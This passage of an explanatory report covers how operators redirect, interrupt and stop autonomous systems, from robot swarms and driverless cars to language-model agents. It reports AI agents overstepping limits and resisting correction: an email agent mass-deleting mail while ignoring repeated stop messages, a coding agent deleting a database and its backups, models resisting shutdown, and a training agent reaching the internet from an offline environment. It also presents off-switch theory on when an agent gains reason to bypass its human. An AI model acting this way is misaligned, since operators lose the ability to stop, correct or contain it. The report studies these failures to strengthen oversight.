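The same difficulty arises with subagents, agents that a main agent uses for parts of its task. Gao and colleagues recommend treating them as tools that the main agent can call. Each subagent then works from its own context, and the operator's message goes to the main agent. Suppose a subagent is updating a website's links to point to a new server while the main agent moves the files. The operator changes the destination, and the main agent starts moving the files there. Unless someone tells the subagent about the change, it will keep adding links to the original destination.

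If the main agent is waiting for the subagent to finish, a queued message will not reach the main agent until the subagent is done, and by then all the links will be wrong. Cancelling the wait helps only if it also stops the subagent. AgentScope agents can take in broadcast messages without replying to them, so a developer could send every change to all the subagents. The main agent would still need to check any work the subagents had finished under the old instruction. Even after receiving the message, a model may not follow it.

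### Swarms that do better when the operator waits

Faster delivery has generally been better in the cases so far, but it is not always better for a robot swarm, in which each robot responds to its neighbours according to simple rules and no robot directs the rest. After an order, the robots need time to settle into a common direction or formation. *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2012) introduced the term neglect benevolence for the idea that an operator may need to leave a swarm alone for a while before giving it a new order.

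Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, gave the idea a formal definition. In simplified form, suppose a swarm is carrying out one order when the operator decides on another. Let s be the time the operator waits before sending it, and let T(s) be the total time until the swarm reaches the new goal, including the wait. Neglect benevolence exists if, for some s greater than zero,

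T(s) < T(0)

The best time to send the order is the s that makes T(s) smallest.

An example shows how waiting can save time. Some robots are close together and have orders to spread out to 10 metres apart. Their spacing x grows at a rate of 0.1 × (target − x) metres per second, so they move faster when they are further from the target. Just as they start, the operator decides that they should be only 8 metres apart. The table gives the time until their spacing settles within 0.1 metres of the new target.

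| Operator waits | Time still needed after the order | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 44 seconds | 44 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 28 seconds | 38 seconds |
| 16 seconds | 0 seconds | 16 seconds |
| 30 seconds | 27 seconds | 57 seconds |

If the operator sends the new order immediately, the robots slow down as they approach 8 metres. If the operator waits, the robots keep heading for 10 metres under the old order, so they reach 8 metres sooner and the operator can stop them there. An operator who waits too long has to bring them back. Waiting helps here only because the old target lies beyond the new one. If the operator wanted the robots to regroup, every second of waiting would make the job longer.

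Nagavalli and colleagues proved that neglect benevolence exists for a class of linear systems, in which the rate of change is proportional to the current state, as in the example. They also developed an algorithm to calculate the best time to send an order and applied it to swarms changing formation. Thome's student project, *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (2014), demonstrated the effect on physical TurtleBots, which are small wheeled robots.

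The proof does not show how often waiting helps with real swarms, or whether people can judge the right moment. In the 2012 experiment by Walker and colleagues, people directed a swarm searching for targets, sometimes with a communication delay. The delay made the swarm harder to control, and a display that predicted its movements helped remove this effect. The researchers found evidence of neglect benevolence, but participants used it in different ways, with two strategies proving equally successful. The experiment therefore does not support a general rule that operators should wait as long as possible between orders.

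Nagavalli and colleagues argued in 2014 that people are limited in their ability to estimate the best moment to give a command, and that software should help them by calculating it. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) reported a follow-up experiment in which people changed a swarm's shape. Even without help, they learned to time their commands close to the calculated optimum. Displays that made it easier to see the quantities on which the robots were trying to agree could improve their performance.

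An operator also has to allow for any delay in the link. In the spacing example, if orders take three seconds to arrive, the operator should send the new order after 13 seconds, when the robots are only about 7.3 metres apart.

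## What language-model agents do with instructions changed mid-task

A language-model agent can receive a new instruction and continue what it was doing, or follow the instruction for a while and then lose track of it. Both may have happened in February 2026, when the OpenClaw agent of Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta, deleted her email in bulk.

Yue had asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to", according to a post quoted by Willison (2026). Goldman (2026) reported in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that this had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it filled the agent's context. The software then compacted the context, replacing it with a shorter summary, and Yue said the agent lost her original instruction in the process.

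Her screenshot of the conversation shows that at 6:00 pm she asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she told it not to do that, then to stop, and finally "STOP OPENCLAW", while it kept issuing commands to clear out old email. She ran to the Mac mini hosting the agent and stopped it by killing all the processes on the machine. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the agent later apologised and said it had saved a rule to its memory requiring approval before it acted.

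Compaction may explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it didn't act on the new messages. The published accounts don't show whether the software held the messages in a queue until the agent finished or the model read them and carried on.

### How compaction drops a restriction

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recreated the first part of the incident. The researchers told an agent using OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b model to suggest emails to delete but not to delete any until told to. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the software compacted it, and the agent received a scripted message to continue, which did not authorise any deletions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but deleted email afterwards in 30.

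The summary had kept the restriction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted email in two of those 25 (8 per cent) and in 28 of the other 75 (37 per cent). When the researchers repeated the restriction in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Repeating an important restriction is therefore worthwhile, but it isn't a reliable safeguard.

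Compaction drops restrictions because its purpose is to let the agent continue its task. The summary concentrates on the goal, the progress so far and the next steps, and a restriction such as "don't delete anything yet" is none of these. Across conversations, tool use and research tasks, the compaction methods the researchers tested kept 17 per cent of such restrictions on average. A separate program that extracted the restrictions and appended them to the summary kept over 90 per cent.

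*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) found a similar pattern in real coding sessions. Compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than instructions about what to build. Yet forcing models with very long contexts to compact earlier barely changed their benchmark scores. A test that grades only the finished program will not detect this problem, because an agent can build what its user wanted while editing files it was told not to touch.

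### Updates in the middle of web tasks

Yue's instruction restricted the task without changing it. InterruptBench, which Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, introduced in April 2026, tests what happens when the task itself changes. It has 165 tasks on five kinds of website: a forum, a shop, a map, a code-hosting service and a system for managing an online shop. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.5 rewrite each request with a flaw and write a follow-up message that corrected it, and they checked the results by hand. There were three kinds of update:

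- An addition supplies a detail that the first request left out.
- A revision corrects a mistake in the first request.
- A retraction withdraws an unnecessary requirement.

The researchers first let the agent finish the flawed request and counted its actions. They then replayed the run and inserted the update, by default 60 per cent of the way through. An agent that had taken ten actions would therefore receive the update after its sixth. They measured recovery by

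SR(k) = tasks completed within k actions of the update ÷ all tasks

When instructions were added mid-task, Claude Opus 4.5 completed about 50 per cent of tasks within ten further actions and 55 per cent within 30. Only about one in ten of the tasks still unfinished after ten actions succeeded later, so an operator who sees no sign of recovery by then should probably step in again.

Some tasks would have succeeded without the update, so each run has a matched baseline in which the agent receives only the flawed request but is judged against the corrected one. The table gives final success rates without and with the update, calculated from the researchers' counts.

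| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% → 55% | 2% → 54% | 30% → 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% → 44% | 4% → 41% | 26% → 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% → 38% | 5% → 37% | 18% → 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% → 30% | 2% → 26% | 16% → 30% |
| Qwen3 | 8% → 27% | 1% → 26% | 20% → 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 8% → 22% | 2% → 18% | 13% → 19% |

Agents clearly used the updates. Revisions made the largest difference because an agent working from a wrong date or product almost never gets the right answer. Retractions made less difference because an agent that still meets a retracted requirement often meets the real ones too.

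The comparison lacks a third condition, in which the agent has the correct request from the start. Opus 4.5 failed 45 per cent of the tasks with additions, but it might have failed many of them even then, so the results don't establish how much harm comes from learning the full request late.

When an agent failed a task both with and without an addition, the update typically made it write more before it failed. The average increase was 2,624 tokens for Haiku 4.5, 1,128 for Sonnet 4.5 and 351 for Opus 4.5. Occasionally, an agent that had succeeded without the update failed with it. This happened in one to five tasks per model with additions and five to ten with retractions. In Sonnet 4.5's four such cases with additions, the agent took about 22 more actions on average with the update. Some of these failures may be due to chance, since results vary between runs.

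Zou and colleagues also report that weaker models did worse when updates came later. This finding is doubtful because Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 have identical results on every website at three of the four times tested, which suggests a copying error. Opus 4.5 did better with later updates, rising from 47 per cent when they came a fifth of the way through the task to 57 per cent at four-fifths.

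An agent can accept an update without acting on it properly. In one example, a user asked how much longer it takes to walk than to drive to Carnegie Mellon University, then added that the trip should start from Randyland, a museum in Pittsburgh. In the failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the map's "From" box and reported times for the wrong journey. In the successful run, it changed the box and recalculated the route before answering. As with reports of finished work, an operator should check what the agent changed instead of relying on its reply.

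InterruptBench's updates don't invalidate work the agent has already done. Zhai and colleagues simulated a harder case, in which the new instruction contradicts an action the agent has already taken while planning an event, arranging travel or publishing a report. The agent then has to repair the effects of that action as well as change its plan.

### Newer models and longer conversations

*When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tested several stronger models released since the InterruptBench study. Unlike InterruptBench, the September 2026 tests compared how each model did on 125 tasks, such as programming, mathematics and database queries, when each task came as one final request and when a simulated user added, replaced and withdrew requirements during a conversation.

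| Model | Final request given directly | Few changes | Many changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59% | 34% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61% | 38% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 38% | 26% |

The percentages count only fully correct answers. All eight models in the study did much worse after many changes. The length of the conversation was not the main cause. The average score was 0.78 for a single request and 0.47 for a changing one, but 0.73 in a control test where the conversation was equally long and the request never changed.

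These conversations were harder than most real ones because the simulated user could replace the value of one requirement up to five times and never summarised what they finally wanted. The models answered only at the end, so this part of the study did not test whether they could redirect work already under way. It does show that better models still had trouble working out which instructions were current, so a user who has changed their mind several times should restate the whole request.

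### Interruptions while a model is reasoning

A message can also reach a model while it is still reasoning, before it has given an answer or chosen an action. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, tested this in a study first released in October 2025. They stopped models partway through mathematics and programming problems, inserted a message and let them continue. Accuracy fell by up to 60 per cent when a change to the problem came late in the reasoning. The study identified three types of failure:

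- In reasoning leakage, a model told to answer immediately continues its reasoning inside the answer, for example in comments in a program. Some answers were ten times longer than usual.
- In panic, a model told to hurry abandons its reasoning almost at once and gives a wrong answer. Accuracy on hard problems fell by up to 30 per cent.
- In self-doubt, a model questions a correction and keeps working on the original problem. When the interruption came 30 per cent of the way through the reasoning, this accounted for about 80 per cent of the errors after an update.

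In one programming problem, a jury awarded scores from 0 to y, and the update changed the range to 1 to y, reducing the number of possible scores from y + 1 to y. The model noticed the change but kept returning to the original wording as if both versions had equal authority.

The researchers tried adding a statement, written as if by the model, that it had verified the update came from the user. This removed the loss of accuracy on the two easier mathematics tests and reduced it on the harder mathematics and programming tests. Evidently, part of the loss occurred because the models could not tell whether to trust the new text. Some suspicion is reasonable, since an agent may read a web page containing text that looks like an instruction. Developers should therefore have the software reliably identify the operator's messages, so that the model doesn't have to judge their source from the wording.

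The study mainly covered open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, because companies don't generally let outsiders insert text into a model's reasoning. The models also had no tools and worked on one problem at a time. Many agents receive messages only between steps, so the 60 per cent figure is not an estimate of how often they fail. The results are a good reason not to tell an agent to hurry when its task is hard.

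### Why an agent keeps to its old goal

One reason is that a new instruction leaves the rest of the context in place. If an agent chose a hotel for a trip to Leeds and the user then changes the destination to York, the hotel is still in the context although the reason for choosing it has gone. Zhang and colleagues point out that a summary may keep such a conclusion because it looks consistent with everything around it.

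One model's average score rose from 0.37 to 0.47 when a program tracked the current requirements and removed outdated ones, along with any conclusions that depended on them. A perfectly accurate list of requirements raised the score to 0.55, still well below the 0.78 for a single direct request. The old conversation was still in the context during that test, so it probably still misled the model.

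An operator may therefore do better to start a new session with one complete request, as long as they save the useful work. However, Wu and colleagues found that with the added sentence, models usually needed less reasoning to continue after an update than to solve the problem from the beginning.

An agent may also continue its original task because other instructions conflict with the new one. Before the incident, Yue had tried to delete every instruction to "be proactive" from her agent's files, but thought she might have missed one. She did not establish whether a leftover instruction contributed. In the compaction experiment, the restated restriction could conflict with a summary that described the job as deleting unwanted email. An operator can reduce this ambiguity by stating which earlier instruction the new one replaces.

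Training can add a third reason. If an agent is rewarded for completing its original request, it gets no practice in switching to a new one. In some experiments, language models have resisted being shut down before they finished a task.

### Training agents to change course

*SteerSearch* (Thakur, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on changing requests helps models that answer questions by searching Wikipedia handle such changes. For example, a model might be looking for the team that Louis Dunbar played for, the Harlem Globetrotters, when the user asks instead how many countries the team has played in. Models trained only on fixed questions sometimes found the evidence for the second question but still answered the first. The researchers call this answer-target anchoring.

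The training method, also called SteerSearch, inserts new questions at varying points during a search and rewards the model for answering the last one. If the model answers an earlier question too soon, the software deletes that answer but keeps the evidence. The table compares SteerSearch with Search-R1, a similar method that trains on fixed questions.

| Model and test | Search-R1 | SteerSearch |
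|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, questions changed mid-search | 11.1% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, questions changed mid-search | 36.6% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary questions | 40.5% | 42.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary questions | 47.2% | 47.3% |

The training helped without making the models worse at ordinary searches. Some of the gain might have come from practising on simpler questions, so the researchers also trained a version of Search-R1 on the same questions, presented all at once, and SteerSearch still did better. The training also helped with conversations written by people, so the models had learned more than the pattern of the artificial tests.

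These are small models, and the advantage shrank when the researchers tested a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, because ordinary training already worked better at that size. The benefit for the largest models may be smaller still. The tests involved finding facts, where a mistake does no damage. SteerSearch is therefore good evidence that developers can train agents to follow changed requests, but not that such training would make an agent stop deleting email.

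In the experiments, leaving completed answers to earlier questions in the context did more harm than leaving unfinished reasoning, which did little. When an operator changes a request, removing or clearly marking finished answers is therefore probably more useful than tidying up every note.

### Corrections that change too little

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes a broader theory of how military agents might escape effective control. Three of the six failures it describes are relevant here. In correction absorption, an agent formally accepts a correction but barely changes what it does. In belief resistance, it gives its own evidence more weight than the operator's judgement. In state divergence, the operator's picture of the agent becomes so outdated that their corrections no longer make sense.

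Sahoo measures correction absorption by a correction impact ratio:

change in behaviour ÷ intended change in behaviour

In the paper's main example, which is hypothetical, a commander tells surveillance drones to ignore a false target. One drone acknowledges the order but moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time away from the target, which gives a ratio of 0.4. Sahoo says the measures still need to be calibrated with real data.

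The experiments support parts of the theory. One agent accepted a correction but did not carry it out, leaving the wrong starting point in the map, and the models that questioned updates showed something like belief resistance. But stale information and uncertainty about who wrote a message are enough to explain both results, without assuming that an agent strategically defends its plan. The experiments also did not test whether operators' corrections stopped making sense as the operators' knowledge of the agent became outdated.

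Sahoo wrongly claims that correction absorption has no equivalent in traditional automation. The rescue helicopter's planner, for example, could accept a small penalty on riverside landing sites and still choose one. The theory also has no separate category for an agent that loses an instruction during compaction, although this is one of the best-supported failures in language-model agents.

The ratio would be useful where operators can state the intended change as a number, such as a share of sensor time. Even then, it measures the size of a change and not its direction, so a drone that moves all its sensor time to a second false target could score 1. Operators would also need to check whether the new behaviour is what they wanted.

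### When an agent has reason to defer

Even an agent that fully understands a correction may have a reason to ignore it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies this with a simple mathematical model. A robot wants to do what is best for a human but isn't sure whether a particular action would be good. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

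Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and switching off is worth 0. Acting immediately has an expected value of

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

If the human always judges correctly, they will allow the good action and stop the bad one. Waiting is then worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

The robot does better by waiting because the human prevents the loss of 20. Now suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. The value of waiting becomes

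0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.2 × e × (−20) = 8 − 12e

This is greater than 4 only if e is less than one third. A robot that is certain the action is good expects 10 from acting and 10 × (1 − e) from waiting, so even a small chance of human error gives it a reason to act.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Human's error rate | Value of acting | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0% | 4 | 8 |
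| 80% | 10% | 4 | 6.8 |
| 80% | 40% | 4 | 3.2 |
| 100% | 0% | 10 | 10 |
| 100% | 10% | 10 | 9 |

A robot is sometimes right to ignore a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. The danger is that the robot decides whether to obey using its own estimate of the probability that its action is right, and that estimate may be wrong. If the human errs 10 per cent of the time, a robot more than about 95 per cent sure of its action will go ahead, even if its confidence comes from a mistake the human has noticed.

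*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that when the human's rationality is limited, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. But uncertainty is not always enough. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that a robot may have reason to bypass even a perfectly rational human when each sees only part of the situation. Suppose a coding agent has confirmed that a folder is a duplicate, but its user sees only a command to delete 10,000 files. The user is right to stop the agent given what they know, but the agent expects a better result if it continues.

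The game also assumes that the agent wants what is best for the human and calculates expected values. Language-model agents don't reliably do either, so the game can't predict what a particular agent will do. But it does give a good reason to train agents to be less confident that they know what their users want. It also supports Bengio and colleagues' call for shutdown mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning, because an agent may be most confident when it is wrong.

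### Learning without avoiding interruptions

An agent that learns from experience can learn to avoid interruption even if nobody intended it to. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. In a simplified calculation, these interruptions reduce the average reward for working outside to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors although its designers wanted it to fetch boxes.

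A learning agent is safely interruptible if, in the long run, it learns to act as if nobody would interrupt it again, so that it neither avoids interruptions nor seeks them. Orseau and Armstrong's method treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour instead of part of the task. When someone interrupts the agent, it follows a separate interruption policy, such as stopping or moving away from a cliff, and then returns to its usual policy.

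Whether this works depends on how the agent learns. Many agents estimate the value of an action by adding the immediate reward to the estimated value of what comes next, multiplied by a discount γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. Two common methods differ in the second part:

- Q-learning uses reward + γ × value of the best next action.
- Sarsa uses reward + γ × value of the next action the agent actually takes.

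Suppose the robot is outside, where its best next action is worth 1, but an interruption forces it to take one worth 0. With γ = 0.9 and no immediate reward, the step that took it outside gets a value of 0.9 under Q-learning and 0 under Sarsa. Repeated interruptions therefore teach a Sarsa agent, but not a Q-learning agent, that going outside is a poor choice. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions and that a simple modification makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. One condition is that interruptions don't always succeed at first, because an agent stopped every time it went outside would never learn what it could do there.

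The proof concerns what an agent learns over a very long time, and it assumes that the interruption policy takes control, so it doesn't guarantee that a language-model agent will obey a typed request to stop. It is more relevant to how developers train such agents. If they score every interrupted run as a failure, they may teach an agent to avoid interruptions, as the warehouse robot learned to do. Orseau and Armstrong warn that discarding those runs can also bias what the agent learns.

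## Stopping, fallback behaviour and human takeover

An operator whose corrections have no effect can still stop the agent or take over from it. Stopping is usually safe for a slow delivery robot on a pavement, but it has serious consequences for some other agents.

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling on a motorway at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour), with another car 40 metres behind it. A car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v travels

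v² ÷ 2a

before it stops. If the self-driving car brakes at 8 metres per second squared, about as hard as it can, it stops in 56 metres. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react, covers 45 metres in that time and then needs another 56 metres to stop, or 101 in all. Only 96 metres are available (the 40-metre gap plus 56), so the second car hits the first. If the self-driving car braked at 3 metres per second squared, it would take 150 metres to stop, and the driver behind would have plenty of room. But if a person were lying in the road 100 metres ahead, the gentle stop would be the deadly one.

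### Four ways to stop

| Way of stopping | What happens | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate halt | The operator cuts off the agent, or its power, in the middle of a step | A half-finished step |
| Controlled halt | The agent brings its current step to a safe end, then stops | The agent keeps acting for a while, perhaps on wrong information |
| Return to a known state | The agent takes further steps to reach a condition its designers judged safe | That condition may not be safe today |
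| Rollback | Software restores an earlier state | Good work disappears too, and effects elsewhere remain |

An immediate halt requires nothing from the agent, so it can work even when the agent is badly wrong about its situation. A controlled halt or a return to a known state requires the agent to perceive and act correctly for a little longer, when there is reason to doubt that it can. A rollback requires a good copy or record from before the trouble, stored where the agent cannot alter or delete it. For example, the coding agent that deleted PocketOS's database also deleted the backups.

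A car that has to stop in traffic usually needs to brake gently, and to pull over if there is room. After a collision it should usually stay where it is, because somebody may be beside it or underneath it.

An aeroplane can't stop in the air, so it needs a known state to return to, such as a holding point where it can circle (the Shadow's response to a lost radio link) or a clear runway. Shutting off the engine and releasing a parachute is a last resort.

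Rollback suits database jobs. Suppose an agent is moving £100 between two accounts, and someone stops it after it has taken the money out of the first but before it has put it into the second. Databases guard against this with transactions, which are groups of changes that take effect together or not at all. The database records the old values and uses them to restore both accounts if the job stops partway. Rollback can't unsend an email telling the customer that the money has arrived. Once a transaction is complete, the operator may have to restore a backup instead, which erases everything customers have done since the backup was made.

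Developers can usually stop a training run immediately without losing much work, because they regularly save checkpoints, which are copies of the numbers that training adjusts. If they save one every hour, stopping at a random moment loses half an hour of work on average. They can also roll back further if they suspect that the model has learned something bad. Rolling back does not undo anything the model did to outside systems during training.

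### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. A human driver in the next lane had hit her first, throwing her into the path of the Cruise car, which struck her at 18.6 miles an hour. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reconstructs the sequence from two investigation reports that Cruise commissioned, and advises readers to assume that both present Cruise as favourably as possible.

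| Seconds after the Cruise car's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The car's software classifies the collision as a side impact |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over the woman |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car begins to pull over, dragging her |
| Within 5 | Remote staff connect to the car's video and sound |
| 5.8 | Wheel slip triggers a gradual stop |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest, having dragged her about 20 feet |

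Cruise had built the car to stay still after some collisions and to pull out of traffic after others. Pulling over was meant to achieve a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that the term is misleading, because such a state may not be the least risky one available. Here the car had already stopped, and pulling over made things much worse.

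The car chose the wrong fallback because its software interpreted the collision incorrectly. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the engineering consultancy Exponent found that the software had not located the woman and had misidentified both the part of the car that hit her and the car's own position. It had tracked her for most of the 38 seconds before the impact but last correctly classified her as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before it. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout the dragging, but the software detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them.

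The car finally stopped because the woman's body was resisting its motion and a wheel began to slip. A crude test of whether the car was moving normally caught this as a fault in its movement, but the software's more detailed diagnosis never recognised that somebody was trapped. Without the crude test, the car might have dragged her as far as 100 feet.

The remote staff were contractors in Arizona, and none was watching the car continuously. When they connected, slightly delayed video showed them the woman on the car's bonnet and the car already pulling over. The car had moved off a twentieth of a second after stopping, too soon for anyone to veto the manoeuvre. If the staff connected at the five-second mark, they had 3.8 seconds to understand the scene and halt the car. They were more useful about eight minutes after the collision, when emergency crews used the car's communication link to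 ask them to keep it still. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no indication that the staff had done so.

Koopman recommends that after a collision a car wait briefly for remote assistance, and not move until its software has established where every nearby pedestrian is, including anyone under the car. This would sometimes block a lane. Cruise had faced heavy criticism over stranded cars that blocked traffic, and Koopman suggests this may have influenced the design, though there is no direct evidence that it did. Waiting is clearly the better default, since a short traffic jam does far less harm than a second injury, but a car stopped on a railway crossing would need an exception.

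In November 2023, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. The recall notice, which NHTSA quotes, says that the software could make a car pull over after a collision "instead of remaining stationary".

### OpenAI's delayed shutdown

On 20 September 2026, an agent in training at OpenAI contacted an outside chatbot from an environment that was supposed to be offline. OpenAI had much longer to respond than a car, which has seconds to choose a fallback. In *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, Stan (2026) gives the times from the company's incident report.

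| Time since the agent's first successful contact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 12 minutes | Monitoring software raises an alert |
| About 15 minutes | A staff member acknowledges the alert |
| About 2 hours 40 minutes | Staff stop the run by hand |

The run should have stopped automatically, but it didn't. Noticing the problem took less than a tenth of the total time, so better monitoring would have saved a few minutes at most. Nearly all the delay came after a person had acknowledged the alert.

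The timeline doesn't show what that person was doing. They may have assumed that the automatic shutdown had worked, as people often do with automatic safeguards. They may have been unable to tell from the alert how serious the problem was, or may have needed someone's permission to stop an expensive run. These possibilities call for different remedies. Staff who wrongly believe a run has stopped need a display that shows whether the computers are still running it, not just whether someone sent a stop command. Staff who are unsure how serious the problem is need better evidence with the alert, and staff without authority need advance permission to stop a run on suspicion.

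Changing the default would help in all three cases. A run could pause automatically ten minutes after an alert unless somebody had examined the alert and cleared the run to continue. That rule would have stopped this run about 22 minutes after the first contact, even if nobody had decided anything. The timer and cut-off would have to be independent of the shutdown mechanism that failed. Staff would also need to test them regularly, because a stop that has never been used may have been broken for months.

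TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI will not resume training the model and plans a fresh run with further alignment improvements. This costs more than returning to the last checkpoint before the incident, but it is a reasonable precaution because a checkpoint from the previous day might contain the same tendency, which the model had had no opportunity to show. OpenAI also paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) reports that this was the company's second training pause in less than three months.

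### How long a takeover takes

If the work has to continue, someone may have to take over from the agent. Most of the evidence on how quickly people can do this comes from drivers, who have an advantage over Cruise's remote staff because they are already in the car.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies covering 4,556 participants. Takeover time ran from a request to take over, or the appearance of a hazard, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. It averaged 2.72 seconds, but the averages in individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The table shows how much the average changed between two conditions in the same study.

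| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| More time available before the hazard or system limit | +1.35 seconds |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 seconds |
| Eyes closed beforehand, compared with staying alert | +1.19 seconds |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 seconds |
| Doing a visual task without holding anything | +0.29 seconds |
| Taking over for the second time | −1.00 second |
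| A warning by sound or vibration instead of a visual one | −1.41 seconds |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic and type of warning each come from five or fewer studies. Age made no clear difference, perhaps because older drivers took over cautiously and early.

The 19.79-second average takeover time came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, and those drivers were not in trouble. People who have time to spare use it to check their mirrors and adjust their seats. A long takeover can therefore mean that the driver was either careful or slow to recover, and the time alone isn't enough to tell which.

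Averages also don't show how long the slowest drivers take, and those drivers matter most for safety. Suppose takeover times average 3.5 seconds with a standard deviation of 1.2 seconds, and follow a log-normal distribution, which is common for reaction times and has a long tail of slow responses. If a car gave seven seconds' warning, twice the average takeover time, about one driver in 80 would still need longer. The studies may have understated how many drivers respond slowly, since some left out people who never responded.

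Nearly all the experiments used simulators, and times on real roads can differ. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, calculated an average takeover time of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers recorded by four manufacturers. These records probably come largely from test drivers whose job is to watch for trouble, so the average does not show that ordinary drivers will take over faster in real cars.

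Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles to find out how much warning a car should give. Experiments had led researchers to recommend between 5 and 15 seconds, depending on the situation. The review proposes calculating the warning time for each takeover as

predicted takeover time + buffer

where the buffer is time for the driver to steady the car and deal with the hazard. Across the studies that reported both figures, the average takeover time was 2.65 seconds and the recommended warnings left an average buffer of 6 seconds. Most of the warning time is thus for what the driver does after taking the controls.

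Liang and colleagues describe an inverted U, in which results improve as the warning extends beyond the minimum the driver needs, then worsen when it becomes unnecessarily long. A driver who sees no danger may mistake an early request for a false alarm. The studies measured success in different ways, so the review doesn't establish which warning length works best.

### Taking control and controlling well

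A driver who takes over from an automated car in one second may do worse than one who takes four. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers with little time to respond reacted quickly but braked or swerved dangerously. Their own analysis measured only takeover time, and they warn that a short time may be a sign of danger, because people respond fastest in emergencies.

In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) examined what happened after real takeovers. They collected 16,446 recordings from 364 drivers whose cars controlled speed and steering under the driver's supervision. They measured safety by time to collision, the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which it is closing. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5 per cent of these, time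 to collision fell lower in the next five seconds than it had in the five seconds before.

A driver who has started to brake has not yet removed the danger. If s is the gap, c the closing speed and b how much harder the driver's car is braking than the one ahead, time to collision changes at the rate

−1 + (s × b ÷ c²)

Time to collision keeps falling until the driver's braking deceleration, b, exceeds c² ÷ s, where c is the closing speed and s is the gap. With a gap of 20 metres and a closing speed of 5 metres per second, time to collision is 4 seconds, and it starts to rise once the driver brakes harder than 1.25 metres per second squared. With the same gap and a closing speed of 10 metres per second, time to collision is 2 seconds and the driver must brake four times as hard, at more than 5 metres per second squared, to make it rise. A delay in taking over therefore leaves the driver less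 time and makes the task harder.

Drivers tended to step in when danger was already growing, and nobody knows what the cars would have done without them, so the 78.5 per cent figure does not show that drivers made matters worse. Wang and Zhou estimate that half of these conflicts had eased within about 2.1 seconds, although about a quarter had not after five. Some of the recordings came from volunteers who use openpilot, an open-source driving system, so these drivers may not be typical. The finding is still good evidence that designers should keep emergency braking and other support active after the person takes over.

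There are no comparable studies of people taking over from software agents. A user who takes over from a coding agent rarely has to act within seconds, but does have to find out which steps are complete, which are half done and which later steps depended on them. A controlled halt can make this easier if the agent's software then uses its records of what the tools did to list the unfinished steps, whereas after an immediate halt the user has to identify them.

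### What EU and US rules require

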